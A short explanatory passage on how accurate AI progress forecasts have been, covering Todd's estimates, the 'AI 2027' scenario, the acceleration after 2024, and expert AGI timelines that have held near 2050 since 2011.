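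Todd suggests that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. "AI 2027", a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the speed it described.

AI started to improve faster in 2024, and Todd didn't know whether the new pace would last. He blames his errors on often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters usually do well to assume that an unusual burst of progress will fade, but this one didn't. Hanson had earlier made the same assumption about neural networks and was also wrong.

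But these were mostly forecasts of test scores and revenue over a year or two. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, which is a reason not to treat a fast rise in test scores as proof that human-level AI will come early. It would be a mistake to move every date ten years later because Moravec was too early, or ten years earlier because the experts of 2024 expected progress to be slower than it was.

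The experts haven't moved their dates for AGI very far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel. In 2011, people at the Oxford conference gave the same year, then 39 years away, for human-level machine intelligence.
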